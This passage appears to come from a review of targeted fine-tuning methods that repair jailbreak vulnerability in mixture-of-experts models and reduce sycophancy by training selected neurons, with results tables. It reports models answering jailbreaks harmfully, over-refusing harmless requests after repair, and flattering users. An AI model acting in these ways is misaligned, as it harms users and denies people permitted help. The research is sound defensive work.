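The method starts with pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request, one plainly and one as a jailbreak, where the model refuses the plain request and answers the jailbreak. Liang and colleagues score each expert by taking how often it is active on the jailbreaks and subtracting how often it is active on the plain requests. An expert active 40% of the time on jailbreaks and 25% of the time on plain requests scores 0.15. They freeze the rest of the model, including the router, and train the highest-scoring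 experts to refuse the jailbreaks. Then they freeze the experts and train the router to route jailbreaks like the plain versions of the same requests. They alternate between these two phases.

The updates covered 10 to 15% of the experts. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, and Liang and colleagues selected 128 experts per batch, with 86 to 96% of the selections in the first four layers. The method therefore selected nearly half of the experts in those layers per batch, so the repair was fairly broad there even though it covered a small part of the whole model.

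The repair was tested on three models with up to 47 billion weights. The table shows two of them before and after training against three jailbreak methods at once.

| Measure | OLMoE before | OLMoE after | Qwen3-30B before | Qwen3-30B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to jailbreaks, range over three methods | 10–47% | 98–100% | 4–9% | 100% |
| Broad knowledge exam | 38% | 42% | 74% | 81% |
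| Grade-school math | 62% | 71% | 94% | 92% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 73% | 72% | 80% | 85% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 17% | 24% | 5% | 24% |

The repair worked on the trait it targeted without clearly reducing ability or truthfulness. Liang and colleagues don't believe the gains on the exam and the math test are real, because the training contained no general-purpose examples. If they are right, these scores can move by seven to nine points without a real change in ability, so a real loss of a few points could go unnoticed.

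The clearest correlated response was over-refusal. The share of harmless requests that Qwen3-30B refused rose almost fivefold. The comparison method, which fine-tuned all the weights on the same goal, did much worse, with over-refusal between 50 and 97%. Restricting the updates therefore reduced the side effect but did not remove it. In one test, skipping the router phase raised OLMoE's over-refusal by about 12 points. Liang and colleagues explain that changes to the experts alter the inputs to later routers, which then send some harmless requests to experts that have learned to refuse.

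To test whether the chosen experts were necessary for the repair, Liang and colleagues restored those experts' original weights in the repaired OLMoE. The share of jailbreaks that got harmless answers fell from 100% to 31%. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen experts lowered it only to 92%. This comparison is weaker than it looks because training had left most of the random experts unchanged, so restoring them did nothing. In a more informative comparison, they trained randomly chosen experts instead of the high-scoring ones, and the model lost general ability and refused more harmless requests.

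Copying only the repaired experts into the original model, to test whether they were sufficient, raised the share of harmless answers from 10% to 74%, about 70% of the full gain. The rest may depend on the changes to the router.

Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights also seemed to fix the weakness, with 99 to 100% harmless answers in OLMoE. To see how, Liang and colleagues recorded which experts the original model used while reading each jailbreak and forced the fine-tuned model to use the same ones. Harmless answers fell to 54 to 61%, compared with 94 to 96% for the RASA model in the same test. Much of the apparent repair had come from sending jailbreaks to experts that already refused them, while the experts behind the harmful answers were only partly repaired.

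A trait that depends on routing can change whenever the routing does, which makes correlated responses possible. Later training unrelated to safety could bring back part of the harmful behavior if it happened to send tokens back to their old experts. Liang and colleagues didn't test later training, but the experiment with the original routing shows that the old behavior was still there.

### Updates to a few neurons

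A developer can also restrict training to individual neurons. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, did this to reduce sycophancy in Gemma-2, a dense model. They trained a classifier to tell sycophantic answers from others and used its weights to find the roughly 3% of feed-forward neurons that best predicted sycophancy. Then they trained the model on non-sycophantic answers and blocked the gradient to all other neurons.

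The table shows how often the version with 2 billion weights chose the sycophantic answer out of two on three sets of questions. For comparison, it includes a method that trains on synthetic examples without selecting neurons and one that trains only 48 attention heads.

| Training | Language research | Politics | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 50% | 90% |
| Synthetic examples | 49% | 49% | 80% |
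| 48 attention heads | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| About 3% of neurons | 50% | 80% | 50% |

Training the selected neurons reduced sycophancy on two sets of questions and increased it by 29 points on the third. So even a tightly restricted update had a large side effect within a single trait. The two reductions are hard to interpret, because a model that chose between the two answers at random would score 50%. O'Brien and colleagues tested only sycophancy, so their results don't show whether refusal or honesty changed.

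Side effects can also be welcome. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) identified ten neurons in Qwen3-4B related to sycophancy and doubled their activations without training. On 50 new prompts with a false premise, the model corrected the user 72% of the time, up from 44%. Its score on 200 TruthfulQA questions rose from 49% to 63%. One would expect this if correcting users and answering truthfully depend on some of the same neurons.

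Training a model to stop giving in to users who are wrong might also make it stop accepting corrections from a reliable document, if the same weights produce both behaviors. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests that what researchers call factual sycophancy is one case of a broader tendency to revise answers in response to information in the conversation. A developer would have to test both kinds of revision to detect the loss, because a test of sycophancy alone would show only the improvement.
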